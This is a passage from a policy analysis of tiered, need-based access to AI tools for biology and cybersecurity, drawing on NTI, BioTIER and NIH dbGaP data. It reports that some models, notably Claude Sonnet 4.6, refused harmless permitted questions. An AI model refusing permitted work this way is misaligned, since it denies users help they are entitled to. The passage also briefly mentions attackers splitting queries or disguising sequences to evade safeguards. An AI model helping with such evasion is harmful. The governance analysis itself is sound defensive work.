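To choose a level, the developer compares its tool with a list of misuse scenarios, such as designing a more harmful toxin or predicting which changes would make a pathogen more virulent. Three things can raise the level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and use across many organisms. The developer has to weigh these factors, since the level 2 example works across many species but still counts as low-risk, apparently because nobody has tested its output in a laboratory.

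Carter and Butchello suggest the following checks, each level adding to the one below:

- **Level 1:** none.
- **Level 2:** an automated check of an email address or phone number, and a check that the applicant belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation can show this. If the institution is unfamiliar, the developer can look for its website.
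- **Level 3:** firmer proof of identity, through a call or a government ID, and a check that the applicant is part of the scientific community. The evidence can be publications, conference participation, an ORCID researcher identifier or an employer with a relevant mission. If that isn't enough, the developer can consider an explanation. The applicant also completes training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.
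- **Level 4:** a check of the project plans, using funding documents, evidence of institutional support or oversight, or a conversation with someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

The checks don't quite match the table. At level 3 the user is supposed to have a reason for using the tool, but the suggested checks mostly establish who she is and whether she is a scientist. A virologist with a long list of publications could pass without saying what she wants the tool for. No one examines the work itself until level 4. That level, the highest, requires the tool to be necessary, but the framework doesn't explain how to test this. The checks show that a project exists and is legitimate, but none of them compares the tool with a safer one that might do the same job.

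Companies that make synthetic DNA are sometimes stricter. When a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, they often request proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello based their checks on this practice but made them less strict, even at level 4.

### Why hosting lowers the requirement

A user who has the whole model can remove its safeguards, train it further and give it to others, and the developer can't take it back. A developer that hosts the model keeps the safeguards in place and can see how people use it. Carter and Butchello therefore let the developer of a hosted tool apply the checks from one level down. They suggest that the developer watch for unusual numbers or patterns of queries, verify heavy users again, and flag requests for designs related to high-risk pathogens.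 Hosting also helps biologists who lack the computers or programming skills to run a model themselves.

Hosting justifies some reduction, but it is hard to see why the reduction should be exactly one level for every tool. Good monitoring reduces risk more than poor monitoring does, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of the methods are underdeveloped. Monitoring can also come too late, since an attacker who needs only one design may have it before anyone looks at the log.

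The reduction would greatly affect OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, because both companies host their restricted models. If they followed the table, applicants would only have to give a reason, even for a level 4 model, and the suggested checks barely test that reason. No applicant would have to document a specific project. Anthropic already requires more for its highest cyber tier, where applicants must explain what they can't do with less access.

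### What the framework is based on

The framework is based on expert judgement. Carter and Butchello first interviewed people behind six cases in which developers or funders had set up, or considered setting up, managed access to biological resources. They then interviewed 15 people about an early version of the framework and collected comments on a full draft at an online workshop on September 24, 2025. They didn't run a trial, so they haven't measured how many malicious applicants would pass the level 2 checks but fail the level 3 checks.

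The interviews are better evidence about practical problems. For example, one small international organisation had built a tool that disguises dangerous genetic sequences, to test whether DNA companies' screening would still catch them. It wanted to share the tool with other researchers without helping someone evade screening. It was considering access tiers based on identity, affiliation with the life sciences and a reasonable explanation for wanting the material. But it had no guidance on how much checking each level of risk required, and expected to spend staff time on every applicant.

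### Grading data instead of tools

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading the data used to train biological models. Its Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already on the internet.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
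| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Identity accreditation |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Use approval |
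| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses more dangerous to humans than the known natural forms | Pre-screening |

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, explains use approval in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. A researcher would tell the data repository what kind of model she intended to develop, with which data and for what purpose. The repository would approve her if she was a legitimate researcher with a good purpose. These questions address purpose more directly than any of NTI's level 3 checks, though she wouldn't have to show that less sensitive data was inadequate. Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay unrestricted and that the top two levels would affect dozens of laboratories at most.

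Bloomfield and colleagues want data at the top two levels hosted in a trusted research environment, where approved researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. By default, the environment would hold only the variables that the stated research requires, which limits access to what someone needs. Carter and Butchello use hosting to replace one level of questions about the user, while Bloomfield and colleagues add it to those questions. Their approach is safer for the most dangerous material, because a reviewer who knows the approved purpose can tell when a result is unrelated to it. It is also more expensive, and they want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use. They would remove the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

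### Grading questions

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, grade the questions that people put to language models. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions for this benchmark, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed, and sorted them into three sets:

- *Related Biology* contains 144 questions that are harmless or only sound dangerous. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models answer these for everyone.
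- *Biomedical DURC* (dual-use research of concern) contains 149 questions, on subjects such as general methods of virus engineering. They would open this material to verified scientists under institutional oversight.
- *Catastrophe Avoidance* contains 249 questions, on subjects such as getting hold of live high-risk pathogens or evading DNA screening. They would remove this material from training data and have models refuse to discuss it with anyone except researchers who test whether the removal worked.

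A separate label marks questions about select agents, the pathogens and toxins that governments regulate most closely. Developers could use this label to withhold some answers even from verified scientists.

As risk rises, Marshall and colleagues go from open access to a check of role and then to refusal, without ever asking about a particular project. This is simpler to run than NTI's framework, and refusal makes sense for information that almost nobody can use legitimately. But refusal goes too far in some cases. The small organisation in NTI's interviews worked on evading DNA screening to improve it. Documentation of the project would distinguish the organisation from a criminal, but under a near-universal refusal it would have no chance to present that documentation.

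### Who decides the level

All three proposals depend on someone assigning levels, and there is no agreed way to do it. Carter and Butchello say that best practices for rating tools don't exist yet, and that even well-resourced developers have judged their own tools ad hoc. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists the lack of standard capability thresholds as a gap among model developers. Pannu said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some developers were making their best guess.

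Clear definitions are hard to write, even for people who know the problems vague ones cause. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research rules for making scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Yet they define their own levels by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They call the levels preliminary and want an independent board to replace the general wording with specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

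Experts also disagree about which ingredients are dangerous. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports doubts that leaving out pathogen data would limit models much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues cite evidence that leaving it out does limit them. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When researchers later trained it on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity.

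That result supports controls on data, but it is a problem for a scheme that rates finished tools. A developer might rate a model at level 2 and release it in full to any legitimate user, who could then make it more dangerous with data the developer never considered. Combining tools causes a similar problem. *From capability uplift to capability governance* argues that the important question for biosecurity is what becomes possible when data, models and other components work together. An AI agent might chain three low-risk tools into a process that deserves a level 4 rating. Carter and Butchello recognise that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight, but their examples rate tools individually.

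The person who chooses the risk level may also have a stake in the choice. A company gets more customers if it rates its product as low risk. Academics have a similar incentive, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a member of university promotion committees. Such committees have learned to reward researchers for releasing software openly, but most still wouldn't give comparable credit for a managed release.

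None of this is a decisive objection to a graded mix, because access by role alone or by need alone also requires someone to decide which capabilities to restrict. If a programme has only one dividing line, a tool wrongly placed below it gets no checks. With four levels, a developer that rates a level 4 tool at level 3 still checks the user's identity and scientific background. But four levels also give people more boundaries to argue about, and the most important is the one above which users must have a specific project.

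### One model at every level

A general-purpose model doesn't fit any single level. It can explain to a schoolchild how vaccines work, and it may also be able to help a virologist fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. If the developer rates the model by its most dangerous ability, the child would need a research project to use it, but rating it by typical use would let anyone get the virology help. Carter and Butchello avoid this problem by covering only specialised tools, but Pannu expects the differences in risk between types of model to "collapse over time" as laboratories connect them in shared workflows.

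The obvious solution is to assign risk levels to requests, as Wybitul's content categories and BioTIER do. The child would get an answer immediately, and the virologist would have to prove her role only when asking about restricted material. The developer could add NTI's project check for the most dangerous requests. Researchers are already grading biological questions in several ways. For example, *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) describes RefusalBench, a benchmark that varies the level of risk while keeping the topic the same.

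Current models are far from applying any shared set of levels. When Marshall and colleagues put their questions to 52 models, refusal rates on the two restricted sets ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Only ten of the 398 restricted questions got a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. Individual models also changed between May and July 2026, when GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. The developers hadn't agreed to follow BioTIER's levels, so a low rate may reflect a different policy rather than an inability to recognise the questions. But if a scientist needs approval for a question in May and not in July, she can't learn much about its risk from the level.

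The strictest models also made more mistakes near the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on restricted questions but answered only 76.3% of the permitted ones, and most of its mistakes involved harmless questions about risky-sounding subjects. A graded programme would make such mistakes less serious, because the user would have to prove something instead of being turned away. They would still be a nuisance if, for example, a student who asked about the history of biological weapons had to submit a project plan.

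Marshall and colleagues tested single questions, so their results don't cover an attacker who splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking ones. To catch such an attacker, the developer would have to grade the whole conversation, or everything the account has asked over several weeks.

He could also go to another developer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 restricted questions. Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this doesn't show that the model would be much use to an attacker, but it is a reason to make levels common to all developers. If one company requires a project for a question that another answers freely, dishonest users will switch models and only honest users will do the paperwork.

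### Whether the approach works for cyber

Marshall and colleagues suggest that their approach might extend to chemical and radiological risks, but they don't mention cyber. Cyber requests are harder to grade by subject. A question about a pandemic virus is usually more dangerous than the same question about a harmless one, but using an exploit for a particular server can be a routine test on one network and a crime on another. A cyber level therefore has to depend on the activity and the target.

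Anthropic's three tiers already work roughly like this. A fuller version might let anyone get help reviewing code, require proof of identity for malware analysis, and require a suitable role and a stated purpose for writing exploits. For a test of critical infrastructure, the developer would also require a named system, the owner's consent and an end date. It could place other tasks using the factors Linder and colleagues proposed, such as how much of an attack the answer would perform.

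Cyber levels would need frequent revision, because an exploit for a newly announced flaw is most dangerous in the days before organisations install the patch and much less useful to a criminal once nearly all have. Dangerous requests are also more common in cyber. Carter and Butchello expect relatively few biological tools to reach levels 3 and 4, but penetration testers write exploits routinely. If each exploit required a project review, the developer would have the workload that grading was meant to avoid. The approach can work only if the project requirement applies to a small top level, about the size of Anthropic's highest tier.

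A graded mix can still exclude people with a strong need. In NTI's framework, each level adds to the checks below it, so a good project doesn't make up for failing an earlier check. The hospital administrator could meet the hardest requirement in the cyber version, because she can name one device, one week and an owner who consents, but she would already have failed the level below because she has no security role. Carter and Butchello let developers accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing, partly because interviewees worried about shutting out scientists from less established institutions. A cyber programme would need a similar exception for the administrator to get as far as being asked about her device.

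## Whether a claimed need can be checked, and by whom

When a developer asks the hospital administrator about her device, she says that the hospital owns the server, that the manufacturer has announced a flaw in it, and that the hospital's director wants it tested this week. A criminal could write the same thing, so the developer has to decide whether to believe her. If it has only her word, requiring a stated need burdens honest people without stopping criminals. But the administrator can usually offer evidence, and how much she can offer depends on the kind of work.

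### Kinds of proof

A developer can rank proof by how little it depends on the applicant. The table ranks the proof in the administrator's case from weakest to strongest.

| Proof | Who produces it | Example | How an impostor could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The applicant, for this application | Her signed statement that the hospital has approved the test | Sign a false statement |
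| Internal document | The applicant or her organisation | The test plan, or the director's email approving it | Forge or edit a document |
| Public record | An outside body, for its own reasons | The manufacturer's notice of the flaw | Cite a genuine record that anyone can find |
| Third-party confirmation | Someone else, in answer to the developer | The director's reply when the developer asks about the test | Have an accomplice reply |

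An attestation is weak proof, but if it turns out to be false, the developer can close the account without having to show that anyone was harmed. Losing an account for a false attestation matters to a testing firm with a reputation, but hardly at all to a thief using a stolen name.

The evidence most independent of the applicant is often the least relevant to the claimed need. An impostor can't easily alter a public record, but most public records show role rather than need, and the manufacturer's notice shows only that the flaw exists. The test plan describes exactly what the administrator wants to do, but she could have written it just for the application. Third-party confirmation can be both independent and relevant if the developer finds the third party itself, rather than calling a number on the application form that may belong to the applicant's friend.

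None of these people can say much about whether the access is necessary. The director knows that the hospital wants the test, but he probably doesn't know whether an ordinary model could do it. The developer can find out more easily, because it has a record of what its safeguards blocked, and a reviewer could give the task to the less capable model and see how far it gets. That wouldn't show whether the hospital could have hired someone instead.

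### Security testing and open-ended research

Authorised security testing is comparatively easy to prove, because the system has an owner whose consent distinguishes the test from a crime. If the owner is a hospital, for example, the AI developer can look it up in a public register, write to the address listed there, and ask whether a named person may attack a named system between two dates. A single reply would confirm both the purpose and the limits of the test.

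For a website, the developer could also give the applicant a random code to publish in the domain's settings, which only someone who controls the domain can do. Companies that issue website certificates already check applicants this way. However, an intruder who has taken over the domain would also pass, and the check doesn't work for a server without its own domain.

Anthropic's published evidence list for red teams does not include contacting the owners of the systems being tested, since in-house teams confirm for themselves that someone approves their tests. One good reason for this may be that a penetration tester's client doesn't want an AI company to know that the client is looking for holes in its own network. Ownership can also be complicated. The hospital may lease its monitors, and the server may run on a cloud company's machines, so the director's consent might not be enough.

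A need for help with open-ended vulnerability research is much harder to prove. Suppose a researcher buys a popular router and wants help finding unknown flaws in it. His receipt shows that he may take his own router apart, but an exploit that works on it will also work on everyone else's. The manufacturer may run a bug bounty, but it is open to anyone, including someone who plans to sell the flaws to criminals. The researcher also can't support his request by naming a specific flaw, because he hasn't found one yet.

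His best evidence is his track record of reporting flaws, so for this kind of work a need rule becomes close to a role rule with an end date. The developer can learn a little more when the grant is up for renewal, though by then he has had the capability for weeks. If the developer sees from its logs that the model helped him find six flaws, and the manufacturer received reports of two, it can ask about the other four.

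### What biologists can show

A virus, unlike a server, has no owner whose consent makes an experiment legitimate, so a reviewer in biology has to look for people who have already examined the project. The project checks in NTI's framework rely on such people: funders, institutional overseers, and colleagues who know the plans.

A grant is probably the best evidence of need an applicant can offer, because the funder read a detailed proposal before paying and the developer can often confirm the award without going through the applicant. But the funder mainly assessed whether the science was good, perhaps three years ago, and may never have considered whether the work required a restricted model. Company scientists usually have no grant to show.

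Biosafety approval is closer to the developer's concern because its reviewers look for danger. But they normally review laboratory work with particular organisms, so they may never see a project done entirely on a computer. A colleague can say whether the project is real and current, but may not be impartial if she is the applicant's co-author or subordinate.

The last two kinds of proof come from inside the applicant's institution. They are useful against a lone impostor, or a scientist whose colleagues don't know what he is up to, but they help very little against a state's front institute, which can vouch for its own staff.

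### How DNA companies check customers

Companies that make synthetic DNA have faced these problems for longer than AI developers. They first compare an order with known sequences. Carter and Butchello say the best practice for an order that resembles nothing dangerous is to check that the customer belongs to an institution. If the order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, companies often add the stricter checks already described, including a biosafety officer's signed approval.

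The companies ask about role for ordinary orders and look for something like need when an order is hazardous. The officer's signature is better evidence than a general reference because it concerns a particular order, which she can compare with the project she has approved. An AI developer that opens a capability for two weeks can't give a reviewer a specific request to check, but it could for a single blocked request.

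The main burden of these checks is the time they take. Someone at the company has to read the documents and follow up on the doubtful ones, and the biosafety officer has to read the order, while the customer waits. The sequence comparison limits this work, because only hazardous orders go on to the fuller check. Carter and Butchello expect AI tool developers to need extra staff and lasting support for similar checks on high-risk tools. They also warn that some developers, especially those with few resources or high staff turnover, would struggle to maintain even a simple registration process. They suggest a shared platform that does the checking for many tools.

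Even careful companies rely on judgement. Carter and Butchello write that decisions about customers require due diligence but "ultimately depend on the good-faith judgments of those making the decisions".

The arrangement also fails if the sequence comparison misses a dangerous sequence. Carter and Butchello cite a study in *Science* that tested whether biological AI tools could disguise such sequences from screening. If a disguised order passes as harmless, the company has no reason to request the biosafety officer's approval. AI developers have the same problem when a safeguard classifier misses a restricted request.

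To measure how well companies check customers, an auditor would have to place recognisable orders with false papers, under proper supervision, and count how many the companies questioned. A test of the sequence comparison doesn't measure this. Feldman and colleagues also point out that a customer refused at home might have the DNA made abroad.

### How NIH reviews projects one at a time

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the larger of the two systems. Its dbGaP database holds genetic and health data from research participants, and the NIH reviews each project for which researchers request data. The danger is different, since misuse would mainly harm participants' privacy, but the system gives some idea of whether anyone can review thousands of projects a year.

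NIH (2026) set out the steps for requesting data in a February statement. The lead scientist describes the proposed research, chooses the datasets, names any collaborators and attests that the data will be secure. An official with legal authority to sign for the institution must approve the request before it goes to a data access committee, whose members are federal employees with relevant expertise.

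The committee mostly checks whether the proposal fits the limits attached to the data. If participants agreed only to research on heart disease, a study of schizophrenia would not fit. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, the committee may also ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or if the research might harm a group of people, for example by stigmatising them. It then approves the request, rejects it or returns it for revision.

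Approval lasts a year. Under NIH rules, the scientist and her team may use the data only for the purposes in the approved research statement. At the end of the year she reports progress, publications and any security problems, and either applies to renew or closes the project. If she closes it, the signing official verifies that she has deleted the data.

NIH checks the purpose of a data request and sets a clear boundary, but pays little attention to whether the researcher needs the data. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, by Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), lists the main things that data access committees check: whether the use fits the data's permitted uses, whether the researcher is qualified, and whether the project has the approvals it needs. None of these checks covers whether the researcher could do the study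 with data that anyone can download.

### Volume, cost and delay

Over a recent two-year period, NIH received an average of 4,430 requests a year from about 1,123 lead scientists. That is nearly four times the 1,200 reviews a year that the graded mix needed in the earlier example, but far below the 60,000 needed to review every piece of work. NIH estimates that a first request takes the scientist 45 minutes and the signing official 30, and that a renewal takes the scientist 15 minutes and the official 18, partly because the system fills in the old answers. These estimates come from simulations and leave out the time a scientist spends working out what to propose.

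NIH spends about $7.5 million a year on its system for registering studies and requesting data, or about $1,700 per access request. The actual cost of handling a request could be lower, because the money also pays for registering studies and submitting data, or higher, because the budget lists software staff, other support staff and equipment but no committee members. A large AI company could afford such a system for its most dangerous capabilities, but a university laboratory with one biological tool could not.

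Committees seem to approve most requests. An undated NIH overview reports that they had approved 20,272 of the 30,374 requests made since 2007, or about two-thirds. The remaining third probably includes requests that committees had returned or not yet decided, so it isn't a rejection rate. One early committee, which handled data from six studies, approved 749 of the 945 project requests it received through 2011, or 79%. Neither figure shows whether the committees caught anyone who was lying, since approval rates could be high because applicants were honest or because reviewers believed false claims.

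That early committee was fairly quick, and its median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. Others have been slower. In NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, an experienced user from Massachusetts General Hospital wrote that several committees took one to three business days, while investigators had been waiting two months for the National Cancer Institute's. That committee had promised in its charter to complete reviews in 21 business days. This is one annoyed user's account, but an average across committees would hide the difference it describes.

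Applicants also wait for steps that come before the committee sees the request. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, included 80 people who had obtained data from dbGaP. Thirty said their first request took less than three months from starting the application to receiving the data, and another thirty said three to four months. Some first needed approval from an ethics board. A delay like this is a nuisance for planned vaccine research, but even the early committee's eight days would be too long for the administrator's one-week test.

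More reviewers would help with checking claimed needs. FASEB (2026), a federation of US biological societies, expected demand for NIH's controlled data to grow and in March urged NIH to pay for more capacity to review requests. It also noted that NIH's repositories use several different access systems.

### Whether reviewers agree, and whether users obey

A reviewer's decision is worth more if another reviewer would have made the same one. Rahimzadeh and colleagues list inconsistent decisions as a growing concern when several committees review requests, but they don't measure how often committees disagree. Their nearest evidence compares a human committee with software. The software turns the participants' consent into standard terms, the researcher labels her project with the same terms, and the software checks whether the two match. It agreed with the committee on all 51 requests.

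This suggests that comparing a purpose with a rule can be close to mechanical once everyone has agreed on the rules and the labels. But the software takes the researcher's labels as given, so it would approve a false purpose if its labels fit the rules. The sample is also small, and staff of the Broad Institute, which runs the software, co-wrote the study. AI developers would find the labels harder to write, because "vaccine development" covers both harmless and dangerous questions, whereas "heart disease research" either falls within a participant's consent or doesn't.

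Committees follow different procedures. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* reports a worldwide survey of committee members, in which 41% of committees required unanimity, 41% required a majority, and 15% left the decision to the chair. One doubtful member can therefore block a request at some committees but be outvoted at others. In 11% of committees one member could process a request alone, while 37% needed the full committee.

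NIH could fairly easily measure how often its committees agree, because projects often request several datasets, and different committees sometimes judge the same proposal as a result. Committees could properly reach different decisions when their datasets have different limits, but NIH could compare cases where the limits are the same.

Records of violations might show whether approved users keep to their purposes. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* counts 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests for data up to July 2018, or about 0.1%. Some had nothing to do with a user's purpose, such as software errors, mistakes by the scientists who supplied the data, and publishing before an agreed date. Users and their institutions must report their own violations within 24 hours of finding them, but a person who secretly used the data for something else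 would be unlikely to report it. The low figure therefore does not necessarily mean that people behave well.

Auditors have found weaknesses that violation counts don't show. In *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls*, the inspector general of the US health department concluded that NIH had not considered the risk from foreign investigators when giving them access. NIH disputed some of the audit's conclusions, according to the law firm Nelson Hardiman. A reviewer can judge a project carefully and still overlook who is behind it, so the older regimes for secrets and pathogens check the person separately.

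### Comparing use with the declared purpose

A developer can keep checking after granting access, which a DNA company can't do after shipping an order. *Know Your Scientist* describes how this might work for a protein-design tool. Software would compare each sequence the tool generates with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it found a resemblance, the host would record the activity and may freeze the output while a person reviews the user's declared purpose.

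This is how a reviewer would tell the influenza researcher from the user who said he was analysing mitochondrial genomes. Sequences that resemble viral proteins fit a vaccine project, but someone studying mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, has no obvious reason to make them.

The mitochondria researcher may have an innocent explanation, such as a new project or a colleague who borrowed his account, so one flag isn't enough to remove him.

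He would have passed if he had falsely claimed to be working on influenza vaccines, just as the tester passes by naming the hospital he means to rob. The check is best at catching people who lied carelessly, changed their plans or lost control of their accounts.

In cybersecurity, the developer would compare targets instead of sequences, but a user can hide the target by pasting in code without saying where it runs, or by giving the machines invented names. The developer would then see a plausible test without knowing what was being tested.

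False alarms are a serious problem because misuse is presumably rare. Suppose five of a programme's 5,000 users are malicious, and the monitoring flags four of them. If it also flags 2% of the honest users, or about 100 people, roughly 96% of those flagged will have done nothing wrong. After a few weeks of investigating mostly false alarms, a reviewer may start clearing cases too quickly. Feldman and colleagues accept that hosts would have to tune their thresholds by experience, and they give no error rates.

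A declared purpose reduces false alarms, since the reviewer can dismiss the influenza case quickly. A vague purpose is less useful. "Vaccine development" would explain almost any viral sequence, so the reviewer would rarely find a mismatch.

Monitoring also requires the developer to look at work that people have good reasons to keep private. A drug company's requests may reveal an unpublished molecule. A penetration tester's requests come close to listing his client's weaknesses, and a thief who stole the developer's logs would get that list for every client. Anthropic's 30-day retention of Mythos data limits how long the developer holds this information, but it also limits how far back a reviewer can look for misuse that happens slowly. Developers could reduce this exposure by keeping full records only for restricted requests and letting a reviewer see them only after something has been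 flagged.

NIH, by contrast, publishes the names and institutions of people who request data, so that research participants and the public can see who uses it. That openness suits genetic research, but a public list of hospitals urgently testing their monitors would be very useful to criminals.

A rule about purpose also needs technical controls behind it. The HHS inspector general's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025) examined NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health information from more than a million volunteers. HIPAA Journal reports that the programme prohibited users from downloading detailed participant data but had no controls to stop them. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it limits access to one project in writing but lets the account do anything.

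### Who should judge

The developer doesn't have to judge need itself. It could leave the decision to the applicant's institution, an independent committee or a government.

| Judge | What it knows | What it wants | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its safeguards and the user's requests | Paying customers, and no scandal | Customers, regulators and courts; applicants see little of its reasoning |
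| Applicant's institution | The person, the project and the colleagues | Success for its own work, and continued access | The developer, which can cut it off; funders and regulators |
| Independent committee | The subject, and similar proposals | A sound decision, with little reason to hurry | Whoever appoints it; the public, if it publishes decisions |
| Government | Criminal and intelligence records | Security, and whatever else its leaders favour | Auditors, courts and legislatures |

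The developer has the best evidence of whether an applicant needs the stronger model, because it knows what the weaker one can do, but it knows much less about the applicant's work. It earns money from each customer it admits, but a disaster involving its model would cost it far more than one subscription brings in. It will probably be careful about the worst risks and generous to large customers, but it has little financial reason to admit an applicant with one urgent device and no budget.

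The applicant's institution knows whether the project is real, but it hired the applicant to do that project, so it has an interest in the project going ahead. Institutions also differ in how strictly they check. When the 2014 survey asked users what ethics approval they had needed for dbGaP data, 16% reported a full board review and 38% an expedited one, while 20% said their institution had waived the requirement and 15% said it had none. Some of this variation may reflect differences between projects, but a developer that accepts an institution's word would have to find out what review the institution had done.

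Feldman and colleagues split the checking between the institution and the host because each has information the other lacks. The host can see that someone has been generating viral proteins at midnight, and the institution can notice that he has fallen out with his supervisor.

An independent committee has no sales target and no stake in the applicant's project. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015), in *From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices*, write that such committees, rather than individual researchers, usually decide on access to genomic data because the scientific, ethical and legal issues are complex. But independent committees may still lack time or openness. In the worldwide survey, 71% of members said their job descriptions did not explicitly include the committee work, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that most committee decisions aren't public. A company could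 also appoint a friendly committee and call it independent.

Governments can check things that nobody else can, such as whether an institute is a front for a foreign weapons programme, and they can prosecute people who lie. But officials may know nothing about an applicant's experiment, even if they can check her criminal record. A government might also favour its own agencies or refuse its critics, and an American agency would have trouble checking a laboratory in Kenya. Feldman and colleagues expect federal vetting for the riskiest biological models to be the hardest of their options to set up, because it needs its own money and staff. They suggest institutions could still do most of the evaluation.

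For client security tests, the developer can most simply ask the system's owner. No committee is likely to know better than a hospital whether the hospital has authorised a test. For the most dangerous biology, the developer would do better to get evidence about the project from the institution and let an independent committee decide. The government would check the people and the institution, and the developer would still supply evidence on whether access is necessary. This process would be slow, so it could work only for a small number of planned projects. For open-ended vulnerability research, changing who decides wouldn't help much, because the proof any decision-maker would want doesn't exist yet when the researcher applies.

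### Figures that would settle the dispute

AI developers could settle much of this by publishing basic data on applications: how many they receive at each tier, how many they approve, refuse and return, the main reasons for refusal, and the median and longest waits. NIH publishes approvals and disapprovals by committee, and such data wouldn't reveal any applicant's secrets.

A developer could test whether reviewers are consistent by giving the same hundred applications to two teams that don't see each other's answers. It could test whether they can spot a false need by hiring outsiders to submit invented projects, with forged documents, among the real ones. The result would be most useful if the developer reported it separately for client tests, open-ended research and biology, because the available proof differs so much between them. The developer should also report how many genuine applicants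 the reviewers refused, because a team that refused everyone would catch every impostor.

After approval, the developer could report how many alerts it investigated, how many were harmless, and how often a user's work no longer matched the declared purpose. It would also have to follow some projects to their end. *DbGaP data access requests* reviewed 2,724 requests that NIH approved between 2007 and 2010 and found a wide range of research, but public reporting was too limited to trace whether it led to long-term benefits. A developer could check whether approved users needed a restricted model by asking them, at the end of each project, what they did with it and comparing the answers with its logs.

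## Which rule better limits misuse by people who pass

Even if reviewers are careful, some people who pass will misuse their access, and some honest users will lose control of theirs. A comparison of the two rules must therefore include what can go wrong after approval. A need rule can help a great deal against people who steal access, but much less against people who lie about their plans.

### Four routes to misuse

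A *dishonest applicant* intends to misuse the capability from the start and lies to get it. An *insider* gets access legitimately and then misuses it. A *stolen account* lets a thief use an honest user's access. In *diversion*, an approved user shares access or outputs with someone who wasn't approved, sometimes without meaning harm, as when a tester lends a colleague his login.

A need test is harder for dishonest applicants to pass than a role test, because they have to invent a project as well as a respectable background. But they will invent a project that suits their plan and apply when they are ready to act, so an end date on their access does little to stop them.

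A rule based on need restricts an insider less if he plans ahead. A tester who attempts misuse in anger on the day he is dismissed may no longer have access, because his last grant may have expired. A tester who has been planning for months can wait for a suitable project or propose one himself, and his employer will probably support the application.

The need test is most useful against theft, because a thief can't use access that the developer has already closed. If he takes over an open account, he can use it only until the grant ends, and his requests may not fit the owner's project, but he may still get what he wants within a few hours.

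A need rule has mixed effects on diversion. An end date stops a borrowed login from working indefinitely, but it doesn't retrieve an exploit the user has already sent to someone else. A strict need rule may even encourage people to share accounts. If a tester's colleague has to wait two weeks for her own approval, she will be tempted to use his account, and if she does, the developer will no longer know who is making the requests.

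### A comparison with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Under a role rule, a developer gives 10,000 people access all year, for a total of 120,000 account-months (one account open for one month). Under a need rule, it approves 1,000 projects a year and opens one account for three months for each, for a total of 3,000 account-months. If every open account is equally likely to be stolen each month, expected thefts are 40 times higher under the role rule. At one theft per 10,000 account-months, the developer would expect 12 thefts a year under the role rule and about one every three years under the need rule.

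Suppose 100 dishonest people apply under each rule. Five pass the role checks and two pass the need checks, so the need rule reduces the number of dishonest people who get access by a factor of only 2.5.

The results differ because the need rule reduces theft even if reviewers believe every applicant. It opens a tenth as many accounts as the role rule and keeps each open for a quarter as long. But the number of dishonest people it admits depends entirely on how well reviewers can tell false projects from real ones, and three months of access may be enough for those who get in.

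The fortyfold figure also depends on most of the 10,000 people having no project. If they have more work, the advantage shrinks quickly.

| Projects under the need rule | Account-months | Reduction from 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 projects, one person each | 3,000 | 40 times |
| 1,000 projects, five people each | 15,000 | 8 times |
| One project a year for each of the 10,000 people | 30,000 | 4 times |
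| Four consecutive projects a year for each of them | 120,000 | None |

Penetration testers with a steady supply of clients would be near the bottom of the table, and biologists who occasionally work on a dangerous virus would be nearer the top.

The need rule's smaller advantage, against dishonest applicants, could become a disadvantage if refused applicants try again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an applicant has almost a 6% chance of getting in within three attempts, compared with 5% for a single attempt under the role rule. People can reapply under a role rule too, but rewriting a project description is much easier than acquiring an accreditation. Anthropic lets refused applicants to its Cyber Verification Program reapply after seven days, which is fair to honest people who forgot a document. A developer can make repeated attempts less useful by comparing each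 application with the applicant's previous one.

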